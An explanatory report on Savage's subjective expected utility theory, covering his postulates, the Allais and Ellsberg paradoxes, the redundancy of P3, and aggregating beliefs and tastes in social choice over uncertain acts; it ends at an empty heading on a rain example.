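# Savage's subjective expected utility and the problem of social choice over uncertain acts

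## Acts, states and outcomes, and what a society has to choose

Subjective expected utility theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty, where the person choosing does not know every fact that affects the result. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954. In it, a person has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each possible result, and prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities are personal, meaning that they measure one person's confidence, and another reasonable person with the same evidence may have different ones. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of postulates behaves as if choosing this way.

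Town councils, parliaments and boards of directors also choose without knowing all the facts, and their members often disagree about what is likely as well as what is good. Social choice theory is the study of how to derive a collective ranking or decision from individual preferences. Its work on uncertain options uses Savage's description of an option.

### The omelette

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972, 2nd ed.; first published 1954) introduces acts, states and outcomes with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, which may be rotten, that must either go into the omelette or be wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unbroken.

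| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The columns are *states*. A state is a full description of everything uncertain that bears on the choice, and exactly one state is true. Two states are enough here because only the condition of the egg is in doubt. A cook who also did not know whether one bad egg ruins a six-egg omelette would need four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Some object that people often do not know what their acts will lead to. Savage's general reply was to include that ignorance in the description of the states.

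An *event* is a set of states. If a cook doesn't know whether each egg in a box of twelve is good or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains twelve of them, and the event that at least one is rotten contains 4,095. The person modelling the choice decides how much of the world to describe. Savage thought that picking a suitably small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and knew of no sharp rule for it.

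Each cell of the table holds an *outcome*, which Savage called a consequence. It is what the person ends up with once the state is known, and it can include anything the person cares about, such as money, health, the approval of friends or the well-being of other people.

Each row is an *act*, a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for instance, assigns "six-egg omelette" to the good state and "no omelette, five good eggs wasted" to the rotten one. Two options with the same outcome in every state count as one act. With six outcomes and two states there are 36 such functions, though this cook can carry out only three. An act can also contain a plan. "Break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" is a different act from "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong go to a restaurant", so a chain of decisions becomes a single choice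 made at the start. Savage admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic this way in full detail.

A *constant act* gives the same outcome in every state. None of the three rows is constant, but Savage needed constant acts to derive preferences among outcomes from preferences among acts. On his definition, a person prefers one outcome to another if they prefer the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second. Some constant acts are strange, such as the one that yields a five-egg omelette and the waste of one good egg even in the state where the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe a traveller who would have to imagine arriving by plane, or something exactly as good, in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. This report discusses this and other objections to Savage's assumptions alongside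 his postulates.

### The formula

Write p(s) for the probability that a person gives to state s, f(s) for the outcome of act f in that state, and u for the person's utility. The *subjective expected utility* (SEU) of the act is

SEU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. The person prefers act f to act g exactly when SEU(f) is the larger number. The probability measure p is the person's *belief*. Notice that u depends on the outcome alone, and not on the state in which the person receives it.

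Some invented numbers will show the formula at work. Let the six-egg omelette be worth 100 to the cook, the five-egg omelette 80, and no omelette with five eggs wasted 0. Having a saucer to wash takes off 8 and wasting one good egg takes off 4. If the chance of a rotten egg is 30%, breaking the egg into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 72 = 86. The same sum for each act, at three different probabilities, gives:

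| Act | 5% chance of rotten | 30% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | **95** | 70 | 20 |
| Break into saucer | 91 | **86** | 76 |
| Throw away | 76.2 | 77.2 | **79.2** |

The best act differs across the three columns, even though the cook's tastes stay the same. Breaking the egg into the bowl is best when the chance of rot is below 10%, breaking it into the saucer is best between 10% and two-thirds, and throwing it away is best above two-thirds.

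The best act can also depend on tastes. Suppose a second cook hates washing up so much that using the saucer loses 30 points instead of 8. For this cook the saucer is never the best act, and the best choice switches from bowl to bin when the chance of rot reaches about 23%. At a 30% chance, the first cook uses a saucer and the second throws the egg away, although they agree on the probability. At 5% they both use the bowl.

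The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Doubling all the first cook's utilities and adding 10 changes the scores in the middle column from 70, 86 and 77.2 to 150, 182 and 164.4, but the ranking does not change. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome is twice as good as another. Two people's utilities also have no common scale, which becomes important when someone wants to add them.

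### Acts and lotteries

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as a ticket that pays ten pounds if a fair coin lands heads. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed an expected utility theory for lotteries in the 1940s. Their theory takes the probabilities as given, so everyone agrees that the ticket has a one-half chance of paying.

Most choices do not come with given probabilities. A trader does not know tomorrow's price, since it depends on what all the other traders do, and a player in a game does not know what the opponents will play. The MIT lecture notes *Decision Making under Uncertainty* use examples like these to explain why economists needed Savage's version of expected utility, in which the analyst infers the probabilities from the person's own preferences.

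An act becomes a lottery only when someone's beliefs assign probabilities to the states. For a cook who thinks the egg is 30% likely to be rotten, breaking it into the saucer is a lottery with a 70% chance of the larger omelette. For a cook who puts the risk at 5%, the same act gives a 95% chance. Conversely, a bet that pays if the egg is good and a bet that pays if it is rotten are different acts, but they are the same lottery for someone who thinks the two states are equally likely.

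Members of a group choosing among lotteries share the same probabilities and can disagree only in their tastes, whereas members choosing among acts each bring their own probabilities. Sprumont (2016) notes in *Strategy-proof Choice of Acts* that a voting rule for choosing lotteries needs to collect at most people's valuations of the outcomes and of risk, while a rule for choosing acts can also collect their beliefs about the world.

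### What changes when a society chooses

Savage remarked that organisations sometimes behave like individual people, and that the theory might therefore apply to families, corporations or nations. But a nation has no beliefs or tastes to put into the formula except those of its citizens, who differ in both.

The standard formulation of the problem comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow supposed that each individual has a definite ranking of "social states", and asked how to derive a ranking for society from the individual ones. A social state is a complete description of society, including who has which goods, how much work each person does, what the government provides, and even "the erection of statues to famous men". In Savage's terms, this is an outcome, not a state. People may rank social states by any standard they like,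 selfish or not, and Arrow's method uses only the order in which they rank them.

Mathematically, the alternatives can be acts. But a person's ranking of acts depends on both how desirable they find the outcomes and how likely they think the states are, and the ranking alone does not show how much each contributed. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, mention public policy and investment as cases where people may disagree about both.

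Suppose a coastal town must decide whether to build a sea wall. The unknown state is whether a great storm surge will strike during the wall's lifetime. Building is a constant act, because whether or not the surge comes, the residents live safely behind a wall, with higher taxes and no beach. If the town does not build, the residents keep a dry town and an open beach if there is no surge, but the town floods if there is one. Let each resident's utility scale run from 0 for the flood to 100 for the dry town with its beach. This scale is a convention and does not mean that a flood would hurt them all equally. Four residents might compare the two acts as follows.

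| Resident | Chance of a surge | Utility of life behind the wall | SEU of building | SEU of not building | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 80 | 80 | 70 | build |
| Ben | 10% | 80 | 80 | 90 | do not build |
| Clara | 30% | 40 | 40 | 70 | do not build |
| David | 70% | 40 | 40 | 30 | build |

Anna has the same tastes as Ben and disagrees with him only about the weather. She and Clara expect the same weather and disagree only about the wall. Anna disagrees with David about both the weather and the wall, but they want the same thing.

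A show of hands would produce a tie, two against two, without recording anyone's reasons. Suppose a hydrologist then persuades everybody that the chance of a surge is 30%. Ben changes sides because 80 is more than 70, and David changes sides because 40 is less than 70. The vote is still tied, but with different people on each side, and further study of storms will now help only if it changes the 30% estimate.

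Some models rule out one kind of disagreement to study the other. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), a society chooses an investment portfolio. Its members all want greater social wealth and have the same attitude to risk, so, like Anna and Ben, they can disagree only in their beliefs. Cases that involve both kinds of disagreement are harder.

The *ex ante Pareto principle* requires society to prefer one act to another if everyone prefers it before the state is known. If Anna and David were the only residents, the town would have to choose the wall. The principle applies whatever people's reasons for their unanimous preference, and much of the difficulty discussed later arises in cases like this one, where people agree on an act but differ in both beliefs and tastes.

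A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns every list of individual preferences into a social preference ranking. This is a strong requirement, and majority voting on pairs of options fails it. In Arrow's illustration, three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. A majority prefers disarmament to cold war, a majority prefers cold war to hot war, and a majority prefers hot war to disarmament, so the majority preferences do not form a ranking. When the options are acts, a theorist can require even more. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) requires society's ranking to have the SEU form, as though society were one of Savage's individuals, with a single belief and a single utility.

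A *social choice function* is a rule that turns every list of reported preferences into one chosen act, rather than a ranking of acts. Bahel and Sprumont (2020) set up the problem this way in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*. The town could, for example, average the four reported chances of a surge, average the four reported utilities of the wall, and choose as a single person with those averages would. The averages are 35% and 60, so building scores 60, not building scores 65, and the town does not build the wall. But David can get the wall by exaggerating his belief. If he claims to be certain of a surge, the average chance rises to 42.5% and the score for not building falls to 57.5, which is below the 60 for building.

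*Dictatorship* means that the social ranking or choice always follows one fixed person's preferences. For rankings, the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) also gives, is that society strictly prefers one option to another whenever the dictator does. Other people can therefore make a difference only where the dictator is indifferent. For choices, Panda and Pramanik assume that every conceivable act is available, so a dictatorial rule selects the dictator's favourite outcome in every state and needs no one's probabilities, including the dictator's.

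## Savage's postulates and the objections to them

Savage's theorem assumes a person who can compare any two acts, including acts that nobody could carry out. Seven postulates, P1 to P7, set conditions that these comparisons must jointly satisfy. The postulates contain no probabilities or numerical utilities, because the theorem is meant to derive both from preferences.

f ≽ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g that they strictly prefer f, and f ~ g that they are indifferent. An outcome x also stands for the constant act that always yields x. For an event E, fEh is the act that gives the outcomes of f if E occurs and the outcomes of h if it does not. If E is sunshine, f a picnic and h a museum visit, then fEh is the plan to picnic if the sun shines and visit the museum otherwise.

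### The seven postulates

*Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* (Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen, 2023) gives, for each postulate except P3, a preference that violates only that postulate. Several of the examples below are from that paper, with prizes added to make them easier to follow.

**P1.** For all acts f, g and h: f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Savage's first postulate requires preferences to be complete and transitive, so a person who satisfies it can put all acts in one order, with ties. Suppose someone wants to avoid a bad outcome but ignores any difference of 75 percentage points or less in its probability. They are indifferent between a 100% chance and a 50% chance of it, and between a 50% chance and no chance, but they prefer no chance to a 100% chance. This breaks transitivity. Completeness is also open to doubt, since most people have never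 thought about most pairs of acts. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) notes that Savage considered a theory with gaps in the ranking and advised against it.

**P2.** For all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E: fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

The acts fEh and gEh have the same outcomes outside E. According to P2, the choice between them should depend only on their outcomes in E, so replacing the shared outcomes with different shared outcomes should not change the choice. This property is called separability across events.

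A preference for predictability can violate P2. Suppose someone will draw one of ten equally likely tickets and win a medal. They value bronze at 0, silver at 2 and gold at 5, but add a bonus equal to the probability of the most likely medal.

| Act | Tickets 1–3 | Tickets 4–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fEh | silver | silver | silver | **3.0** |
| gEh | bronze | gold | silver | 2.5 |
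| fEh′ | silver | silver | gold | 4.0 |
| gEh′ | bronze | gold | gold | **4.2** |

E is the event of drawing one of the first five tickets. The person prefers f's medals on E to g's if the other five tickets all pay silver, but prefers g's if they all pay gold.

P2 makes it possible to define *conditional preference*. A person weakly prefers f to g given E, written f ≽ᴇ g, if fEh ≽ gEh for every act h. Without P2, the preference between fEh and gEh might depend on h. An event E is *null* if fEh ~ gEh for all acts f, g and h, which means the person doesn't care what an act yields if E happens. This is usually because they are sure E will not happen. But Pawitan and Lee point out that for someone who doesn't care what happens to their wealth after they die, life-threatening events are also null, however likely the person thinks they are.

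**P3.** For all outcomes x and y, every non-null event E and every act h: x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh.

P3 requires the person to rank outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs. Someone who prefers sunglasses to an umbrella as a sure gift, but prefers the umbrella if it rains, violates P3. A defender can reply that the real outcomes are things like staying dry, and that the person ranks those consistently. P3 concerns only the order of outcomes, so the gap between two outcomes can still be larger in some states than in others.

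**P4.** For all outcomes with x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, and all events A and B: xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

The act xAy is a bet on A, with x as the prize for winning and y for losing. If someone would rather bet on A than on B, the natural explanation is that they think A is more likely. P4 supports this explanation by requiring the same choice for every pair of prizes.

Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. To them, fifty pounds is worth 3 and getting nothing is worth 0 in any weather, while a taxi ride home is worth 2 in the rain and 1 in dry weather. If the prize is fifty pounds, a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather are each worth 1.5. If the prize is the taxi ride, the bet on rain is worth 1 and the bet on dry weather is worth 0.5. The person ranks the three outcomes the same way in both kinds of weather, so P3 holds, but their preference between the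 bets depends on the prize.

**P5.** There are outcomes x and y such that x ≻ y.

Only a person who is indifferent between all outcomes breaks P5. Such a person's choices would reveal nothing about what they believe.

**P6.** If f ≻ g, then for every outcome x there is a partition of the states into finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ such that xAᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xAᵢg for every i.

A partition divides the states into events of which exactly one will occur. P6 means that for any outcome x, however good or bad, the person can divide the states into events so small that changing either act's outcome to x in any one of them leaves the preference unchanged. If x is death, someone who prefers ten pounds to five must still prefer the ten pounds when death replaces it in one of these events. Someone who would accept no risk of death for an extra five pounds violates P6.

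P6 also fails for the omelette cook, who has only two states. At a 30% chance of rot, using the saucer had an expected utility of 86 and throwing the egg away 77.2. Replacing the saucer act's outcome with one worth 0 would lower its expected utility to 64.4 if done in the rotten state, or to 21.6 if done in the good state. Either change would reverse the preference, and the states cannot be divided further. Yet this cook maximises expected utility. P6 is what Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) call a richness axiom, a technical condition that the proof uses but expected utility does not imply. A theorist can often satisfy it by adding an endless series of coin tosses to the description of each state.

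**P7.** For all acts f and g and every event E: if f ≽ᴇ g(s) for every state s in E, then f ≽ᴇ g; and if g(s) ≽ᴇ f for every state s in E, then g ≽ᴇ f.

Here g(s) is the constant act that yields, in every state, what g yields in state s. Under P7, if f is at least as good as every outcome g might yield, then f is at least as good as g. Given the other six postulates, P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

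The counterexample, which Harju and colleagues adapted from Savage, is accordingly strange. Someone draws a ticket from all the positive whole numbers. The probability of drawing an odd number is one-half, a multiple of ten one-tenth, and so on, while each single number has a probability of zero. The person scores an act by the probability that it pays more than m pounds, in the limit as m grows, minus the probability that it pays exactly one pound. Every fixed payment scores 0, except one pound, which scores –1. Let g pay the number on the ticket, and let f pay the number if it is even and two pounds if it is odd. Then g scores 1 and f scores 0.5. The person prefers f to every sum that g could pay, but prefers g to f.

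When a person satisfies all seven postulates, only one probability measure fits their preferences, and their utility function is bounded and unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Savage obtained the probabilities from preferences among bets and the utilities from preferences among gambles. P3, P4 and P7 use constant acts, and philosophers dispute whether people can have meaningful preferences about some constant acts.

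### Why P3 is redundant

Teachers and researchers used Savage's list of postulates for more than sixty years before Hartmann (2020) showed in *Savage's P3 is Redundant* that P3 follows from P1, P2, P4 and P7 alone.

Take two outcomes with x ≽ y. The act yEx yields y if E occurs and x otherwise. Since x is at least as good as both of these outcomes, P7 gives x ≽ yEx. The constant act x and the act yEx differ only on E, so P2 gives x ≽ᴇ y. Therefore, no event can reverse the ranking of two outcomes, and two outcomes that are equally good overall are equally good given any event.

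It remains to show that strict preferences between outcomes stay strict given a non-null event E. Suppose instead that x ≻ y but x ~ᴇ y. Then xEy ~ y, so the person values a bet on E no more than a bet on an impossible event. By P4, the same is true for any other pair of prizes, so the person is indifferent between all outcomes given E. P7 extends this indifference to all acts, so E is null. This contradiction completes the proof of P3.

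The taxi example shows why P4 is needed to make P3 redundant. If the ride is worth 0 in dry weather instead of 1, the person still prefers a taxi ride to nothing overall, but is indifferent between them given dry weather. Dry weather isn't null, because the person still cares about getting fifty pounds then. These preferences violate P3 but satisfy P1, P2 and P7. Pawitan and Lee attribute the redundancy of P3 to P7 and do not mention P4, but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) say in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that it also depends on P4.

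Hartmann's original article misstated P5 and P6. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected them and noted that the redundancy result uses neither. In 1970, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn stated P7 with strict preference in the "if" clauses, which makes it look weaker than Savage's version. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proved that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6, so P3 is redundant with either one.

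P3 is needed in the simpler theory that most students learn, where every act has finitely many outcomes and P1 to P6 are enough for the theorem. Harju and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why nobody noticed earlier that P3 is redundant in the full theory. Their examples show that none of the other six postulates follows from the rest. Without P3, the postulates no longer need the concept of a null event.

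### The sure-thing principle

Savage's argument for P2 and P3 begins with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. He put it more formally in a passage that an anthology reprinted as *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 1988). If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that an event had occurred, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it had not, then the person does not prefer f to g.

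Savage did not make the sure-thing principle a postulate, because his theory contains preferences among acts and cannot describe what a person would do after learning something. He treated it as a loose principle that suggested P2, P3 and P7. Most later writers use the name for P2 alone.

Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish two interpretations of "if he knew". On one, the businessman compares buying and not buying given a Republican victory, holding everything outside that event fixed. Much may remain uncertain even after the election. Given P1, reasoning case by case in this sense is equivalent to P2. To see why P2 is sufficient, let f be buying, g not buying and E a Republican victory. Since the businessman prefers f to g given E, P2 implies that he prefers f to gEf, the act of not buying if the Republican wins and buying otherwise. Since he also prefers f to g if E does not occur, he prefers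 gEf to g. By transitivity, he prefers f to g.

On the other interpretation, knowing who has won determines the outcome of buying and the outcome of not buying. For each possible winner, the businessman compares these two outcomes as if they were certain. Given P1, this kind of case-by-case reasoning is equivalent to P3.

Some arguments need both P2 and P3. Baccelli and Hartmann add an independent candidate to the election. If the Republican wins, the businessman prefers the definite outcome of buying. If the Democrat wins, he would rather not have bought, and if the independent wins, he would rather have bought, but he prefers buying when he considers those two possibilities together. It seems to follow that he should buy. Neither postulate alone supports this conclusion, so Baccelli and Hartmann propose formalizing Savage's principle as a combined condition that does.

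Other authors think P2 goes beyond what the businessman's story can justify. Pawitan and Lee observe that the businessman considers two acts, whereas P2 concerns four. Liu, in *The sure-thing principle and P2*, argues that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle Savage intended. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, identify the additional assumption. The sure-thing principle links what people would choose if they knew that E had occurred to what they choose when they do not know. P2 also assumes that their choice when they know E has occurred does not depend on what they would have received if it had not. A person who would feel worse about losing a gamble if the alternative had been a certain fortune might reject this assumption while accepting the principle.

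### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to participants at a conference in Paris in 1952. The first was between gamble I, which gives $500,000 for certain, and gamble II, which gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between gamble III, which gives an 11% chance of $500,000, and gamble IV, which gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million. A draw from a hundred numbered tickets can represent all four gambles.

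| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The problem is famous for the answers I in the first choice and IV in the second. I and II pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do III and IV. On the other eleven tickets, I matches III and II matches IV. By P2, a person who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

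No utility function can make both answers maximise expected utility. Let a be the gain in utility from nothing to $500,000, and b the further gain from $500,000 to $2.5 million. The expected utility of I minus that of II is

0.01a – 0.10b.

The expected utility of III minus that of IV is also 0.01a − 0.10b. Choosing I means that a is more than ten times b, while choosing IV means that it is less. Risk aversion can explain either choice alone, but not both. Distrust of the stated odds can't explain both either, because whatever probabilities replaced 0.01 and 0.10 would appear in both differences.

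How often people give inconsistent answers depends heavily on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top prize, and when participants see each gamble as a simple list of probabilities. Some other designs tend to produce the reverse pattern.

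Esponda and Vespa found that 19.1% of participants gave answers that violated P2 in the standard version of the Allais problem, a fairly low rate. The prizes were imaginary sums of $100 million and $500 million. The experimenters described them ball by ball, much as the table above lists them by ticket, which makes the shared part of the gambles easy to see. Their main experiment had 742 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each saw one of five problems in one of two versions, an average of about 74 people per version.

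Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, found that participants departed from expected utility more often as the real-money stakes rose.

### Ellsberg's urn

The odds in Allais's problem are all known, but in 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in which some odds are unknown. An urn contains 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The participant bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

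| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, one-third for I and two-thirds for IV. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*. It violates P2 because the two pairs differ only in the yellow payoff, which is $0 for both I and II and $100 for both III and IV.

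Again, no SEU representation can fit. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for the three colours, and suppose they would rather have $100 than nothing. Preferring I to II means that

r > b.

Preferring IV to III means that b + y > r + y, and therefore that

b > r.

The result does not depend on how much the person values the money. No probabilities fit the usual answers to Ellsberg's problem, just as no utilities fit the usual answers to Allais's, so Ellsberg's problem challenges the idea that people have the kind of belief Savage's theory attributes to them.

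People violate P2 much more often in this problem than in Allais's. Esponda and Vespa, using three colours and a real prize of $10, found that 57.7% of participants in the standard version violated it. This included 50.9% who chose the bets with known odds both times and 6.8% who chose the bets with unknown odds both times. The second pattern is just as inconsistent with P2, but it is not ambiguity aversion.

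### Are the violations mistakes?

Allais tested Savage in Paris, and Savage gave the usual answers. He later rewrote the gambles as a table of tickets and saw that his choice should depend only on tickets 1 to 11. He still preferred I to II, so he changed his other preference to III over IV. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he described this as correcting an error.

Pawitan and Lee ask why he changed that answer and not the first. P2 requires only that the two answers match, so choosing II and IV would also have satisfied it. By reflecting, Savage could see that something was wrong with the pair, but he needed a further judgement about money and risk to decide which answer to give up.

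Savage's reply treats his postulates as norms for how a person should choose. Evidence that people choose differently does not refute them, just as common errors in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. But Savage held that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to go wrong, and decide in each case whether to keep their first impression or follow the theory. On this view, violations count against a postulate only when people still endorse them after careful thought.

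Ellsberg claimed to have found such violations when he tested colleagues and prominent economists and statisticians. Some followed P2 from the start, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu. Others violated it and did not want to change their answers after reconsidering the postulates. According to Ellsberg, one of these was Savage, whom he tested in February 1958. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, searched Savage's correspondence and found no denial of this account, even in private letters. Savage had dismissed his answers to Allais as an error, but there is no record of him doing the same with his answers to Ellsberg's urn problem.

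Ellsberg concluded that aversion to unknown odds can be reasonable. He argued that people with little information may have no single probability for black that deserves their confidence, and that they may sensibly take this into account when they choose. The Yale economist William Fellner reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He thought that people might give less weight to an event when they were unsure of its probability, and that doing so would not be irrational.

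Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, defended Savage. Raiffa admitted that he was inclined to violate the postulates himself, but felt guilty about it. As Zappia recounts, he presented Ellsberg's problem to experimental subjects in a rearranged table, and those who had first violated the postulates then chose consistently. He concluded that people need to learn how to think about uncertainty. Ellsberg answered that the new table left out significant information from the original. If so, the subjects may have been responding to a different problem, and their change of mind would not settle the dispute.

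Esponda and Vespa changed how the urn problem was presented without changing the information. In their second version, they told participants what they would receive if the ball was the colour on which both bets paid the same, then asked them which bet they wanted if it was one of the other two colours. Participants still had to choose before the draw, so the options were the same as in the standard version. The rate of violations fell by about half. In a further experiment, they told participants that the choice mattered only for two of the colours, but did not ask them to imagine that one of those had come up. This produced no statistically significant reduction.

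These results partly support Raiffa, since many people who violate P2 seem to do so because they have trouble reasoning about a situation that has not happened yet. But about half of the violations remained, and those could reflect a real aversion to unknown odds. In the Allais problem, about as many people became inconsistent under the new version as became consistent, so the overall rate hardly changed.

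Another argument against ambiguity aversion concerns someone who makes both of Ellsberg's choices on the same draw. Bets I and IV together pay $100 whatever the colour of the ball, and so do II and III. Pawitan and Lee describe a person who dislikes the unknown odds and would sell II for $30 and III for $65. A buyer could pay $95 for the two and be certain of collecting $100. This shows that the person should not price the bets separately when someone can buy both. It is less clear that it shows anything wrong with preferring I to II when that is the only choice on offer. The unknown proportion of black balls makes II uncertain, and that uncertainty cancels out only when II is combined with III.

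Savage's letters, in Zappia's account, show that he would have seriously considered a more general theory if his critics had worked out its revised postulates in mathematical detail, which neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had done. Such theories arrived in the 1980s. One of the best known is the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person considers a set of probability measures and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, the lowest chances of winning bets I to IV are one-third, zero, one-third and two-thirds. A person who follows this rule will choose I over II and IV over III, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

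The rule has its own drawback. Baccelli and Hartmann note that people who follow it never prefer an act that is worse in every event, but may fail to prefer one that is better in some events and worse in none. In the urn example, the lowest chance of black is zero, so a person using the rule is indifferent between a free bet on black and no bet. Yet black is not a null event for them, because adding it to a bet on yellow raises the lowest chance of winning from zero to two-thirds.

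## How probability and utility are derived from preference

Savage's representation theorem connects the seven postulates to expected utility. A person's preferences among acts satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability measure P on the events and a bounded, non-constant utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all acts f and g,

f ≽ g exactly when E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)].

Here E[u(f)] is the subjective expected utility of f.

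Only one probability measure fits the preferences, provided that utility does not vary with the state. The utility function u is unique apart from its zero and unit, so any other that fits has the form au + b, where a is positive. It is also bounded, meaning that utility cannot rise or fall without limit.

The probability measure is *finitely additive*, meaning that if A and B cannot both occur, the probability that one of them occurs is P(A) + P(B). In addition, for every event A and every fraction r, some part of A has probability r × P(A). Pawitan and Lee call the measure non-atomic, but Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that, for finitely additive measures, this second property is stronger than the usual one of having no atoms (events that cannot be split into less likely parts).

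The person does not have to know their own probabilities or utilities, or do any calculation.

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed deriving both probability and utility from choices, but few people knew of his theory before Savage's book appeared. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had studied rankings of events by likelihood. Savage begins his proof with such a ranking, converts it into numerical probabilities, and then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of lotteries to obtain utilities.

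### Ranking events by bets

Given two outcomes with x ≻ y, event A is *at least as likely as* event B for this person if xAy ≽ xBy, meaning that they would at least as soon get the better outcome if A occurs as get it if B occurs. P5 guarantees that such a pair of outcomes exists, and P4 guarantees that every such pair gives the same answer.

A *qualitative probability* is a ranking of events with three properties:

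1. The person can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. No event is less likely than the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
3. If C cannot occur together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savage's Foundations of Statistics*, proves in full that P1 to P5 imply all three. The third property comes from P2. Suppose someone would rather bet on rain than on snow, and the bookmaker offers to also pay out on either bet if the day is dry and windy. Both bets gain the same payment in the same states, so the preference should not change. Savage compared C to a consolation prize.

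### From a ranking to numbers

The ranking contains no numbers yet, but P6 makes it possible to add them. Applied to bets, P6 means that if A is more likely than B, the person can divide the states into events so unlikely that adding any one of them to B still leaves B less likely than A.

Savage defended this condition with the example of a coin. Suppose you would rather stake a prize on A than on B. You could choose a coin, not necessarily a fair one, and plan enough tosses that you would still prefer A even if the bet on B also paid out on one particular sequence of heads and tails. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed that a person can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. Savage found his own condition easier to accept, although it implies theirs.

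The hard part is showing that every event can be split into two equally likely halves. Savage divides an event into two main parts and a remainder, such that neither main part is more likely than the other combined with the remainder. He then repeatedly moves pieces of the remainder into the main parts. Each time, the pieces he moves are together at least as likely as what he leaves, so the remainder eventually becomes less likely than any given non-null event. After infinitely many steps, the two main parts are equally likely, and anything left over can go into either.

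Savage halves the set of all states n times to obtain 2ⁿ equally likely events. If k is the largest number of these pieces whose union is no more likely than an event B, then P(B) is between k/2ⁿ and (k + 1)/2ⁿ. These bounds converge to a single number as n grows. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, calls this the core of Savage's argument, and adds that it takes substantial work to check that the resulting numbers are additive and reproduce the original ranking. Uniqueness is easier to see, because any probability measure that agrees with the ranking must give each piece a probability of 1/2ⁿ and therefore satisfy the same bounds.

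Koopman would have objected to P6, which implies that two events with equal probability are always equally likely. He held that an event with zero probability can still be more likely than an impossible one. His example was a marksman shooting at a wall, where an ideal point on the bullet might hit an ideal line on the wall. Savage replied that the point and line are mathematical idealisations, and that the probability is above zero if they are replaced with a dot and a band, however small.

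### An example: the probability of rain

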